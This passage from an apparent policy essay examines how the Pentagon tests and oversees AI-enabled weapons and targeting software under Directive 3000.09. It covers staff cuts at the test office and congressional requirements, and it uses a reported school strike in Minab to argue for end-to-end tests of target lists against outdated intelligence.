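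A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, its targets, its surroundings or the enemy's expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. This is one of the directive's best features because it covers changes in enemy tactics as well as in software. However, if the enemy adapts and the weapon stays the same, the directive requires monitoring to identify when more testing is necessary but doesn't clearly require the three officials to review the weapon again.

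Responsibility for the tests is divided. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing and takes part in the decision to start development. He also oversees CDAO and the effort to remove barriers to faster adoption, so he has reasons to want both thorough tests and quick ones. The main check on him is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is outside the programmes' chain of command. It approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standard, including when facing possible enemy action.

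In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It previously had 94 staff, according to James O'Donnell's *The Pentagon is gutting the team that tests AI and weapons systems* (MIT Technology Review, 2025). Hegseth's memorandum describes the lost functions as redundant or not required by law. This is partly right, since the armed services run most of the trials themselves and the office mainly oversees them. But a weapon that changes every few weeks needs more oversight than one that never changes, and the office now has about half as many people to provide it.

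Congress has also added duties through the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09, and the act for fiscal 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 orders a Pentagon team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, and to assess major AI systems by January 2028. This could eventually give the Pentagon the common test standard it lacks, though many of the models in use today will be obsolete by then.

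In the meantime, the directive may change. The presidential memorandum that ordered its revision in June 2026 also requires AI to be tested for security and reliability, according to Mondaq. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending in July. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that "compresses" testing. Outsiders will find this difficult to check because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the current version, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) points out.

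Congress may also write some limits into law. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision in the next defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The provision would settle who is responsible for an attack, but that person would still need reliable information about what is at the target.

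### The school in Minab

Testing a model may reveal little about failures that arise when people use it, as a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab illustrates. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The strike on the school killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

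The causes remain in dispute. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, and said a human makes the final decision.

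If outdated intelligence was the cause, every component could have passed its tests. A model might correctly identify a military building in an old image, planning software might copy the right coordinates, and the missile might hit them exactly. An accuracy test on labelled images wouldn't detect that the information was out of date, because the labels describe the building on the day of the photograph.

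Suppose a model misidentifies 1% of the 1,000 buildings on a list, and 5% of the buildings have changed use since the last image. The list would contain about ten recognition errors and 50 outdated entries. Cutting the model's error rate to 0.1% would remove about nine of the recognition errors but none of the outdated entries, so checking the date of every image would help far more than retraining the model.

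A useful test would cover the whole path from the intelligence file to the decision to attack. In an exercise, testers could include buildings that used to be barracks and are now schools, and place recent evidence of the change in another database. They would then count how many of these buildings reach the final target list and check whether anyone who raises a warning can get a target removed. They should run the exercise at wartime speed. A single team checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams sharing the work would have almost half an hour for each, which might be enough to find evidence that a building is now a school.

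American rules may not require such a test for targeting software. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that recommends targets without firing at them. Its definition of an unintended attack also doesn't fit this case well, because a commander who relies on an old file intends to hit that building. CSIS proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which could bring it under the directive's testing rules.

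The British directive already covers planning tools, and it recommends that an expert check the output when AI supports an important or risky decision. For a target list, that expert would need to know the date of the latest image of each building and the date when somebody last confirmed the building's use. The expert would also need the authority to remove a building from the list if either date was too old.
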